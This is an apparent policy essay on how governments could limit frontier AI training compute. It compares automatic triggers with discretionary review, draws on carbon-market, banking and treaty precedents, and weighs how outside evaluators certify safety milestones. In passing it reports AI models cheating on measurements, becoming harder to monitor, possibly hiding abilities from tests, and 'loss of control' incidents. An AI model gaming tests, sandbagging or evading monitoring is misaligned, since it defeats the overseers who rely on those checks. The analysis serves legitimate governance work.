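The best-known argument for automatic triggers is speed. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected to its proposals for slowing American companies because writing a US regulation routinely takes 12 to 24 months. An agency has to publish a draft, collect comments, answer them in writing and publish a final version, and then a judge can freeze the rule while companies sue. The reader added that Congress would have to act first, because no existing statute mentions training runs or capability caps, and estimated that the whole process would take four to six years. At the industry's present pace, training compute grows fivefold in one year, 25-fold in two and more than 600-fold in four.

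Another reader replied that Congress can pass a bill in days when it sees an emergency, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Congress did rescue the airlines within 11 days, but that was after a disaster, and a compute limit is supposed to act before one. Even after a disaster, by the first reader's count, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act took about eight months from the fall of Enron and the Dodd-Frank Act about 15 months from the financial collapse.

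The objection is strongest against a limit that needs a new regulation for each change. If legislators write the formula once, they go through the slow process only once, and every later change is a calculation. Winter and Bullock suggest something in between in *Radical Optionality*. They want governments to build the capacity to regulate before they need it, with definitions that officials can update faster than statutory ones.

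### Promises made before the pressure arrives

A promise to slow down is easy to keep until there is evidence that a slowdown is needed. By then a company has bought the chips and a rival is close behind. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best when it is time to act. Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause in those circumstances. Governments can still change their minds under an automatic trigger, but they have to repeal or amend a rule in public, whereas a discretionary reviewer can simply find that the latest case does not qualify.

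A formula can also give companies a range to plan around, which an unconstrained reviewer does not. If the annual allowance must lie between 0 and 0.4 OOM, a developer planning a data centre knows that the limit in three years will be between 1 and about 16 times today's.

Lobbying and political favouritism are further reasons to limit judgement. The AI Futures Project thinks a well-run ceiling on risk would be better than a fixed restriction on compute, but it warns that companies will press the assessors to find their AI safe. It also thinks a ceiling based on judgement is easier for a hostile government to abuse. Officials could single out a disfavoured company by finding it too risky, which they could not do under a rule that gives every company the same share of compute for research.

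OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argues that democratic processes, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. A formula that a legislature has debated meets that standard better than a series of decisions by officials, but the legislature has to know what to put in the formula.

### Evidence that nobody listed

A formula can use only the kinds of evidence its drafters anticipated. Nobody drafting a rule in early 2023 would have included a decline in the readability of a model's reasoning, because the reasoning models of 2024 did not exist yet. OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor was among the most important safety findings of 2026, and a reviewer could have acted on it at once.

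Measures also stop tracking what they were meant to measure, especially once people have a reason to influence them, a problem often called Goodhart's law. When GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made its measured time horizon depend on the scoring convention, METR could fall back on other evidence, which a formula would not allow.

A simple rule can also have most of its effect at the wrong time. In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a fixed limit on the share of compute used for AI research gains most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The Project would prefer to gain that time later, when the risk is higher and more capable AI could help with safety research. A reviewer could save the strictest limits for that stage.

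Automatic triggers also need defined terms. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, notes that Congress required companies to report serious cyber incidents in 2022 and that four years later there is still no settled definition of which ones count. A rule that automatically cut compute growth after every "critical safety incident" could likewise have no effect for years because nobody had defined the term. In the same commentary, the Institute criticises a proposed federal framework under which a government body would have to evaluate models before release, but the developer could release a model anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline. This is also an automatic rule, and an understaffed agency would trigger it by working too slowly.

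### Calero's two options

Calero describes an automatic and a partly discretionary way to run a slowdown. The automatic one uses circuit-breakers that trip when a measurement crosses a threshold, because central decision-making is slow and AI progress is fast. The partly discretionary one follows a pre-announced path unless somebody overrides it.

US stock exchanges use circuit-breakers that stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, as happened four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with halts at falls of 5% and 7%. It halted trading on the first trading day and again three days later, and regulators suspended it the same week. A common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before a halt locked them in, which brought the halt on sooner. An AI developer that saw a measurement nearing its threshold would have a similar incentive to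 start its largest run early. The authority could remove that incentive by applying the lower limit to runs still under way when the breaker trips.

The two options differ most when the measurement fails. Suppose models are forecast to become dangerous in about four years. The authority could publish a path with yearly allowances of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 OOM, which add up to 0.6 OOM and permit fourfold growth. Or it could allow 0.3 OOM a year until a breaker trips. If a flawed test never trips the breaker, the limit grows 16-fold in four years. The path would have slowed growth even though the test missed the danger. But if the danger is actually ten years away, the path gives up most of that growth for little benefit, unless somebody overrides it.

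Calero sees no single best trigger for runaway automated research and suggests combining several measures, such as staff productivity, the share of compute a company uses to run its own models for research, and the growth of benchmark scores. Suppose each of three measures catches 80% of real accelerations and gives a false alarm in 10% of ordinary years. If their errors are independent, a breaker that needs two of the three would catch about 90% of accelerations and give a false alarm in about 3% of ordinary years. The improvement disappears if one cause, such as a model that hides its ability, spoils all three.

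The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also favours an if-then rule for automated research. It would set thresholds on the activities most likely to be dangerous. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives for the company to move compute and staff to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. This is gentler than a cut in permitted compute because the company still makes the final choice.

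Calero is torn about when a government should set up whichever option it prefers. A weak version now would be easier to pass, and officials could tighten it later. But once a government has the power to slow AI, it may use that power when another tool would work better.

### The EU carbon market's automatic reserve

Since 2019 the European Union's carbon market has had an automatic adjustment rule called the market stability reserve. Large emitters must hold one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and governments auction many of the allowances. After the 2008 financial crisis, output fell and companies built up about two billion spare allowances, which kept the price too low to discourage much pollution. The reserve takes allowances out of future auctions when too many are in circulation and puts some back when there are too few.

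| Allowances in circulation at the end of the year | Change to auctions over 12 months from the next September |
|---|---|
| Over 1,096 million | The reserve withholds 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 to 1,096 million | It withholds the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | None |
| Under 400 million | It releases 100 million |

At the end of 2024, for example, about 1,148 million allowances were in circulation, so the rule withheld a number equal to 24% of that total, or 276 million, starting in September 2025.

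When the pandemic unexpectedly cut emissions in 2020, the number of allowances in circulation rose from about 1,385 million to 1,579 million. Under the rule, the amount withheld rose from 333 million to 379 million without a vote or an emergency meeting. The rule, a tighter overall cap and expensive gas all contributed to the rise in the price of an allowance from under €10 in early 2018 to over €100 in February 2023.

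The rule in the second row of the table fixes a flaw in an earlier version, under which 834 million allowances in circulation led to a cut of about 200 million, while 832 million led to none. A tiny difference in the count could therefore move the price of carbon. The EU is making a similar change to the reserve for its new carbon market in road transport and buildings. According to The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*, a provisional deal would release allowances gradually once the number in circulation falls below 260 million. A compute rule with large steps between permitted levels would have the same flaw as the earlier version.

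Politicians have also intervened in the formula. Since 2023, the EU has cancelled any allowances in the reserve above 400 million, more than 3 billion in all. After EU leaders raised the issue of high energy prices in March 2026, the European Commission proposed to stop the cancellations indefinitely, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. The member states preferred to suspend them until the end of 2030 and then double the threshold to 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). On 20 October, negotiators for the member states and the Parliament settled on a threshold of 700 million. The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances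 in the ETS reserve*, an automated vote-tracking page.

*Bruxelles-ul salută acordul politic privind consolidarea stabilității și rezilienței pe termen lung*, in Income Magazine, reports that the Commission said the change kept the reserve's rules-based design. But the EU's climate commissioner called it a firm response to what EU leaders had asked for the week before. The formula had moved the lobbying from individual decisions to the numbers in the rule. That is still an improvement in one respect, because an official with discretion could have granted the whole request almost immediately. Changing the rule took about eight months from the leaders' complaint to the Parliament's vote, and the new threshold ended up much closer to the old one than the Commission had wanted.

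The comparison with AI fails mainly on measurement. The reserve's input is a count of permits that governments issued and recorded, so a company cannot make it look lower by deliberately doing badly on a test. A tonne of carbon dioxide also does the same damage wherever it comes from, but Calero notes that a FLOP in frontier research isn't interchangeable with a FLOP at a start-up. The reserve's mistakes are also easier to correct. If it releases too many allowances one year, it can withhold more the next, but an authority that permits too large a training run cannot undo what the developer learned.

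### The bank buffer, a formula that guides

After the 2008 crisis, banking regulators agreed on a countercyclical capital buffer, which makes banks fund more of their lending with shareholders' money during a boom so that they can absorb losses in a slump. The international rules include a formula. Regulators take the ratio of a country's total private credit to its GDP, as a percentage, and subtract the ratio's long-run trend to get the credit gap in percentage points.

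buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

The buffer is zero if the gap is below 2 points and 2.5% if it is above 10. With a gap of 6, it is 1.25%, so a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra £1.25 billion of capital. National authorities must calculate this figure and take it into account, but they may set a different buffer if they explain why.

The formula has a serious defect in a recession, because falling output raises the credit ratio even if nobody borrows more. If credit is 150% of GDP and GDP falls by a tenth, the ratio rises to 167%. A gap that had been zero would grow to almost 17 points, and the formula would set the buffer at its full 2.5% when bank lending is most needed.

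Before the pandemic, the formula gave a buffer of zero for Britain, because the lending boom of the 2000s had pushed the long-run trend far above current credit. The Bank of England's committee judged that risks were normal rather than low and used its discretion to set the buffer at 1%. On 11 March 2020 it cut the buffer to zero with immediate effect, which it said would support up to £190 billion of lending. If the committee had followed the formula, it would have had nothing to release. The US Federal Reserve had the same discretion but kept its buffer at zero from 2016 to 2024, so it had no such buffer to release in 2020.

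Both results depended on the people in charge, and frontier AI has no equivalent of an independent central bank whose inspectors can demand a bank's records. Regulators could also check the credit formula against decades of banking crises in many countries. AI catastrophes have no comparable history, so an AI formula would start with thresholds that are closer to guesses. Banks usually get up to 12 months' notice of a higher buffer, while cuts take effect at once, because in a crisis the danger is too little lending. An AI authority would need the opposite timing, with tighter limits taking effect at once and looser ones only after notice.

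### The Montreal Protocol's adjustments

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its limits apply to a weighted total:

calculated level = sum of (tonnes of each chemical × its ozone-depleting potential)

CFC-11, once common in foams and refrigerators, has an ozone-depleting potential of 1, and the solvent CFC-113 has one of 0.8. A country that made 100 tonnes of each would have a calculated level of 180. These weights serve the same purpose as an estimate of algorithmic efficiency would in a compute limit, and countries can revise them.

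Under the Montreal Protocol, expert panels review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years. Any country may then propose an adjustment, which it must circulate six months before the meeting that decides on it. If the countries can't agree, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed ones. An adopted adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it. Countries have generally settled adjustments by consensus.

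The process changed the limits quickly for a treaty. The original text would have halved the use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In 1990, as evidence of ozone damage grew, the countries agreed to end their use by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. These adjustments took effect in about eight and ten months. Adding new chemicals required amendments, which bind only the countries that ratify them. The amendments from the same two meetings took about 25 and 19 months to take effect. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 state by about 2040.

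Discretion also let members ask for exemptions. When developed countries were due to stop using methyl bromide, a farm pesticide, in 2005, the United States obtained permission to keep using more than a third of its earlier amount, and smaller exemptions continued for over a decade.

The Protocol had three advantages that an AI limit would lack. Scientists could measure ozone with satellites and ground stations, without help from the companies that made the chemicals. Those companies were developing substitutes and stood to profit from selling them. And no government feared that a rival would gain a military advantage by making more refrigerant. The Protocol's two-thirds voting rule would also be less effective for AI, because so much frontier computing is in the United States and China. Such a vote can bind a reluctant minority of countries, but it has little effect if those two can refuse.

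The precedents also show that automatic rules are not always the fastest.

| Process | Time before the limit changes | Growth in training compute meanwhile, at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the bank buffer | Immediate, once the authority decides | Negligible |
| EU carbon reserve | 8 months after the year-end count | 2.9-fold |
| Rise in the bank buffer | Up to 12 months | Up to 5-fold |
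| Montreal adjustment | 14 to 16 months, with six months' notice | 6.5- to 8.5-fold |
| New US regulation, by the blog reader's estimate | 12 to 24 months | 5- to 25-fold |

The quickest change came from a committee that already had the legal power to act, and the slowest came from officials who would first have to write a rule. The carbon reserve needs no decision, but its yearly count delays it by eight months.

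### The dispute over Plan A

Rival governments face a harder version of this choice because no court or legislature has authority over them. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a US–Chinese deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. A critic calls it half a deal in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*. The plan explains how each country would monitor the other's use of compute and how each could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down, but not how they would decide what to prohibit.

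The critic uses an example from the plan itself, in which a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for AI models to keep learning on the job. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban in both countries. More generally, a practice ends up banned when most nations, weighted by bargaining power, think it is unsafe.

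The critic says that agreements exist to narrow this kind of bargaining, as the World Trade Organization's dispute system is supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to let a rival disable a growing part of their economy without knowing what would happen first. The critic also suspects that the gap exists because a procedure that satisfied the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

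One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author argued that even without one, open research and the threat of mutual destruction, with disputes settled case by case, would be a significant improvement on the present. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments less likely to sign. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air. There is no comparable signal for dangerous AI, and experts disagree, so each side would worry that the other might use the threat for unrelated reasons.

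The author and the critic are partly answering different questions. The author is probably right that the deal would be better than no deal if both governments kept to it. The critic doubts whether they would sign it, and the promise of an improvement does not resolve that doubt. An automatic formula would not resolve it either, because the 2031 dispute is about a technique that no formula would have listed. The plan lacks a default that applies while the governments disagree.

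### Revising limits in the Institute's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's example agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), sets default rules. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors and could use only techniques on an approved list.

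That list would settle the 2031 dispute, at least for now. A new method of continual learning would stay prohibited for all but small runs until a technical body added it to the list, and either government could veto the addition. The ban would hold without agreement on whether the method was dangerous.

The draft has several ways to revise its limits, at different speeds:

- In an emergency, the head of the technical body can change the compute thresholds at once. The change lapses after 30 days unless the executive council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto.
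- The technical body can propose ordinary changes to thresholds and definitions. It tests models from the permitted range to learn whether the thresholds are still low enough. Either council member can block its proposals.
- Amendments to the agreement itself need the consent of every council member. Other countries may suggest them but have no vote.
- A conference of all the parties reviews the agreement every three years, an interval that Scher and colleagues say may need to be shorter.

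A country that objects to another's behavior can demand an explanation, which is due within five days. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

Scher and colleagues present the need for consensus as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it makes tightening them equally hard. The default protects against new techniques but not against gradual erosion of the limits as algorithms improve. If algorithms improved threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would after three years match what a run 27 times larger achieves today, and one veto could keep the threshold unchanged. The draft reduces this problem by also banning much of the research that produces such gains, but Scher and colleagues concede that some progress may be impossible to stop. A country that disliked an emergency cut could also wait 30 days and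 then refuse to extend it.

A formula could lower the threshold each year by the estimated gain in efficiency unless both governments agreed otherwise, so neither could stop the tightening alone. The estimate would then become the point of dispute, as the cancellation threshold did in the EU.

### Automatic tightening with reviewed loosening

The simplest mixed design uses a formula to cut growth and a body of reviewers to restore it. The formula removes the delay before a cut and the chance to lobby against it, and the reviewers ensure that no single test result can loosen the limit. This suits the evidence on AI, because a high score on a test for a dangerous ability is stronger evidence that a model has the ability than a low score is that it doesn't.

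It can also leave the limit too tight. The detector that Ho and colleagues tested gave a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no real acceleration. Suppose each alarm freezes a growth allowance of 0.4 OOM a year until reviewers clear it, which takes six months. Each false alarm would then remove 0.2 OOM of growth, and if false alarms occurred in 38% of years, they would remove about a fifth of all permitted growth. Slow or hostile reviewers could remove much more. A review deadline would limit the loss, but a justified cut would then lapse if reviewers couldn't agree. An authority might accept a cut that lasts until somebody lifts it after a serious incident, but the brief hold suggested earlier would do less harm after a statistical alarm.

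### Overrides with published reasons

An override lets officials depart from the formula when it gives an absurd result, as the credit formula would in a recession. If they must publish their reasons, outsiders can see who asked for the change and compare the reasons with what happens later.

This design prevents a bad measurement from determining the limit, but it lets officials override the rule whenever it becomes inconvenient. Publishing reasons is a weaker check in AI than in banking because much of the evidence is commercially sensitive, as the redactions in METR's review of Anthropic showed. If officials say that confidential test results justify faster growth, the public learns very little.

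The authority could make it harder to loosen the limit by override than to tighten it. One official might be able to order a freeze, as in the Institute's draft, while faster growth would need a vote of the whole board, and the permission would expire after six months. Expiry dates alone may not keep such permissions temporary. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to reapply for methyl bromide exemptions, and the United States still obtained them for years. Each renewal should therefore be smaller than the last unless new evidence supports an exception.

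### Exceptions when a rival speeds up

A country that limits its own developers may want to loosen the limit if a rival does not follow. The AI Futures Project proposes a ceiling on risk that works this way. The United States would set the ceiling assuming that China doesn't regulate adequately, lower it if China did, and raise it if China accelerated. Such an exception makes a limit easier to accept and prevents a careful country from falling far behind a reckless one. But it allows the most growth when competition is fiercest and companies are most tempted to cut corners on safety.

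The London naval treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons but let its members build larger ones if a country outside the treaty did. Japan had refused to sign and would not disclose its plans. In 1938 Britain, France and the United States raised the limit to 45,000 tons because they suspected, without confirmation, that Japan was building larger ships. Japan was in fact building ships of well over 60,000 tons, but the clause would also have let them raise the limit if they had been wrong.

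How much a wrong guess matters depends on how closely a country matches its rival. Suppose two countries each follow the rule

allowance = 0.2 + k × (estimated growth of the rival − 0.2)

where k is 1 for full matching and 0.5 for half. Both start at 0.2 OOM a year, and each overestimates the other's growth by 0.2 every year.

| Year | Allowance with full matching (OOM) | Allowance with half matching (OOM) |
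|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.375 |
| Later | Rises without end | Approaches 0.4 |

With full matching, two countries that both want to go slowly can race each other because of a mistaken estimate. Half matching limits the damage, but a country using it falls somewhat behind a rival that really is accelerating. Under either rule, runaway growth could be prevented by a maximum allowance or by requiring a country to show the other side its evidence before using the exception. Showing the evidence would also give the other side a chance to prove the estimate wrong.

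The exception may also be less necessary than it looks. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that he now wants the United States to regulate first and then invite China to match it. He argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese progress builds largely on American progress. The AI Futures Project explains that Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. If that is right, loosening the American limit as soon as China closed part of the gap would also speed China up. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic and estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

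## Who certifies that a trigger has been met

Whether a formula or a board sets the compute limit, someone has to certify that a milestone was reached or that an incident was serious, and developers hold most of the evidence. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and the terms show how much a certifier could see without legal powers.

### One claim from start to finish

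Suppose a developer has tried the blind audit from the sample milestone on its own models, with good results, and now asks for the reward, an extra 0.2 OOM of growth for a year. The procedure below is hypothetical.

| Step | Time allowed | What the certifier needs | If the deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing | 10 days | The claim, the audit method and the assumptions behind them | The claim counts as complete and moves on |
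| Evidence | 30 days | Copies of the model, training records, staff interviews | The claim lapses |
| Repeat tests | 60 days | Computing power and permission to retrain copies of the model | The old allowance stays and a second certifier takes over |
| Finding | 20 days | The right to publish reasons | The old allowance stays, and any later credit counts from the day the finding was due |
| Appeal | 90 days | The full, unredacted record | The original finding stands |

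The claim being certified has to be specific enough that it could be proved false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers.

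*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) would also require the developer to list and defend the assumptions behind its evidence. A blind audit, for example, depends on planted flaws resembling real ones, and a test of dangerous abilities depends on the testers having drawn out everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart think that developers cannot currently justify many of these assumptions, and they want development to halt when a developer fails to do so. If a developer is claiming faster growth, the certifier can respond more mildly by refusing the credit.

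Handing over evidence was the weakest part of outside access in 2026. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had two days on site at first and six in total. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

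A certifier needs training records and conversations with staff as well as the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model.

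OpenAI restricts assessors' conversations with its employees. Under its agreement with Apollo, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet.

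If a developer claims to have met a safety milestone but misses the evidence deadline, the claim should lapse, since the developer holds the records and wants the reward. A developer under investigation for an incident gains from delay, so its compute allowance should fall until it hands over the records.

When the certifier repeats the tests, it has to control the software around the model as well as the questions. OpenAI notes in a post on third-party evaluations that a model's results now depend on this software, which determines the model's tools, its budget and how it recovers from mistakes. The certifier should first run the developer's setup to see whether it can reproduce the result, then run its own. In the sample milestone, an independent laboratory would also retrain copies of the model to plant new flaws, which requires much deeper access than sending the model questions.

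A certifier's missed deadline should not bring automatic approval, which it would under OpenAI's June blueprint for a federal law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) suggests a time-limited extension instead. For a growth claim, the old allowance can stay in force while another certifier takes over. If the extra 0.2 OOM builds up evenly over the year, a 60-day delay leaves the developer's limit about 7% lower than it would have been. Backdating the credit removes that loss, so a certifier cannot penalize a developer by delaying.

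The finding should be "met", "not met" or "cannot tell", and "cannot tell" should count as a refusal. *Audit Cards* (2025), which surveyed 28 earlier works on AI evaluation, lists six things that readers of such a finding need to know: who the auditor was, what the audit covered, how the auditor tested, what the auditor had access to, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the result. A legal scheme would have to require these disclosures because disclosure practices vary by evaluator, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry.

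Readers may still not see the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses a stricter condition, under which the nonprofit research lab cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A compute limit would depend heavily on evidence about those models, so the certifier should at least give the authority an unredacted report.

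*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use. But a developer could repair the one flaw an audit exposed and then argue that the finding was out of date, so the certifier should judge the model as the developer submitted it.

The finding must also name the models it covers. In May 2026, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February case did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was low, partly because it did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, although Anthropic already had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview.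 No rule attached any consequence to the finding.

The certifier has to decide how many incidents occurred. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The sample penalty scale cuts growth by 0.1 OOM for a promptly reported incident that does little damage. Eighty such cuts would total 8 OOM and shrink the limit by a factor of 100 million, so the rule would need to define when related failures count as one incident.

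Someone outside the company needs to decide appeals. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That committee is independent of management but still part of OpenAI's structure. Under a law, appeals could go to a court or a standing panel. The finding would stay in force during the appeal, so nobody would gain by appealing just to delay a cut. Whistleblowers and outside researchers should also be able to challenge a pass. If only developers could appeal, mistakes in their favour would never come up for review.

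### Possible certifiers

The developer has the most knowledge and could certify a claim fastest. But it would then be giving itself permission to train a larger model, and the history of voluntary commitments shows that a company can narrow a condition shortly before it applies. Developers should file claims and supply evidence, but someone else should decide whether the milestone has been met.

A paid auditor has separate management but may still want to keep the client happy. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator and will fund the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they became partners in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies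 they assess. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic's fee, but a harsh finding could damage a much wider business relationship. Khan mentions rotating auditors and having someone other than the client choose them as standard remedies.

The terms for embedded evaluators, who work inside the company they assess, varied widely in 2026, according to the assessors' announcements, Mowshowitz and Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

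| Evaluator and company | Staff and time | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Not announced | Material for reviewing one chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
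| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, including their raw reasoning, and selected tests | A report on released models only, subject to redactions |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closest to what a certifier needs, but it excludes information that matters for certification. The sample certificate lapses if the developer substantially changes the model's architecture, and METR would have to rely on Anthropic's word about whether that had happened. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shares some information with evaluators instead of the public because it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. A certifier with legal duties of secrecy could see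 more than an evaluator the company admits voluntarily.

OpenAI's arrangements are weaker than the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Transluce, whose staff OpenAI approves in advance, says its access is not comparable to an employee's. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within it, but only on agreed terms. Goodfire, the fourth assessor, will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes the help and considers all four assessors good choices.

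Still, the pilots go well beyond a test shortly before release, and OpenAI started them voluntarily. They also show how long the work takes. Apollo's four months are about the same as the 120 days in the hypothetical procedure before any appeal. At the industry's unrestricted pace, training compute grows by about 70% in that time, so an evaluator who arrived only after a developer filed a claim would often finish after the model was outdated. Evaluators already inside the company could start at once.

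Working inside a company can also make evaluators reluctant to criticise it. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Unpaid work protects independence, but it limits assessors to what donors will fund. A public body could instead collect an industry levy and use it to pay evaluators, without letting developers choose them.

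The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute are the obvious government certifiers. Governments hold classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor has. According to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the UK institute has built one of the world's largest AI safety evaluation teams since November 2023, and it agreed early on to test models jointly with its American counterpart.

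Khan argues that private auditors make sense where there are too many cases for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessment could therefore be faster to set up as well as more independent. The main difficulty is finding staff. A draft House bill implies about $100 million a year for CAISI, but Khan expects a shortage of expert staff, whom AI companies can pay more. An institute that recruits from those companies also needs rules to keep former employees from assessing their old employers. In a late-2026 podcast episode, Rob Wiblin suggests that Congress could fund CAISI through spending bills that are hard for a president to veto.

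Government certifiers can also face political pressure. A government that wanted its companies to win a race could press its own institute to approve their milestones, and one that disliked a company could press for rejection. An international panel would dilute that influence, but governments would have to agree on its members. The AI Futures Project expects that choosing auditors would be harder for the United States and China together than for the United States alone, and thinks each might demand more access to the other's companies to check compliance. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, either country could block an ordinary change to the compute thresholds. If each had the same veto over certification, the panel might never certify a milestone for either country's companies.

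The last option is to ask several assessors and average their answers. For its ceiling on risk, the AI Futures Project suggests giving several third parties employee-level access and taking a weighted average of their estimates, with the same weights for every company. But the method of averaging could decide the outcome. Suppose the ceiling is 1% a month and three assessors estimate the risk at 0.2%, 1% and 5%. The company would fail if the estimates were combined using the mean, which is about 2.1%, but pass using the median, which is 1%.

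The choice between mean and median also affects which assessors companies have reason to lobby. If the authority uses the mean, persuading the most worried assessor to lower their estimate from 5% to 1% cuts the average to 0.7%. The median would stay at 1% however far that assessor moved within that range. A median is harder for one biased assessor to shift, but it would also fail to reflect a real danger that only one assessor had found. Publishing the individual estimates would at least show how far the assessors disagreed.

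So far there are few such estimates to average. For METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May, four companies let outsiders examine internal models and private evidence. METR gave the companies a say over which confidential evidence it published but no editorial control. The AI Futures Project points out that even this report contained no numerical estimate of risk. Aviation regulators, by contrast, can require the chance of a catastrophic failure to stay below one in a billion per flight hour, because engineers can test parts and study a long record of flights.

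### How often a certificate would be wrong

Even an honest certifier will sometimes approve a milestone that the developer has not reached. How often this happens depends on how accurate the test is and what share of developers' claims are true.

If developers filed 1,000 claims and 300 were true, a test that passes 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones would pass 270 true claims and 140 false ones. About 66% of the claims that passed (270 of 410) would therefore be true. A second, independent test with the same pass rates would pass 243 of those true claims and 28 of the false ones, so about 90% of the claims that passed both tests would be true.

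| Rule for certifying | True claims certified, of 300 | False claims certified, of 700 | Chance that a certified claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass one test | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| Pass two tests out of two | 243 | 28 | 90% |
| Pass at least one test out of three | 300 | 342 | 47% |
| Pass at least two tests out of three | 292 | 73 | 80% |

The third rule is worse than a single test because each extra attempt gives a false claim another chance to pass. The authority should therefore fix the number of tests before the first one and count every result. If it wants to protect developers from bad luck, it can require two passes out of three, which certifies almost every true claim and only about half as many false ones as a single test does.

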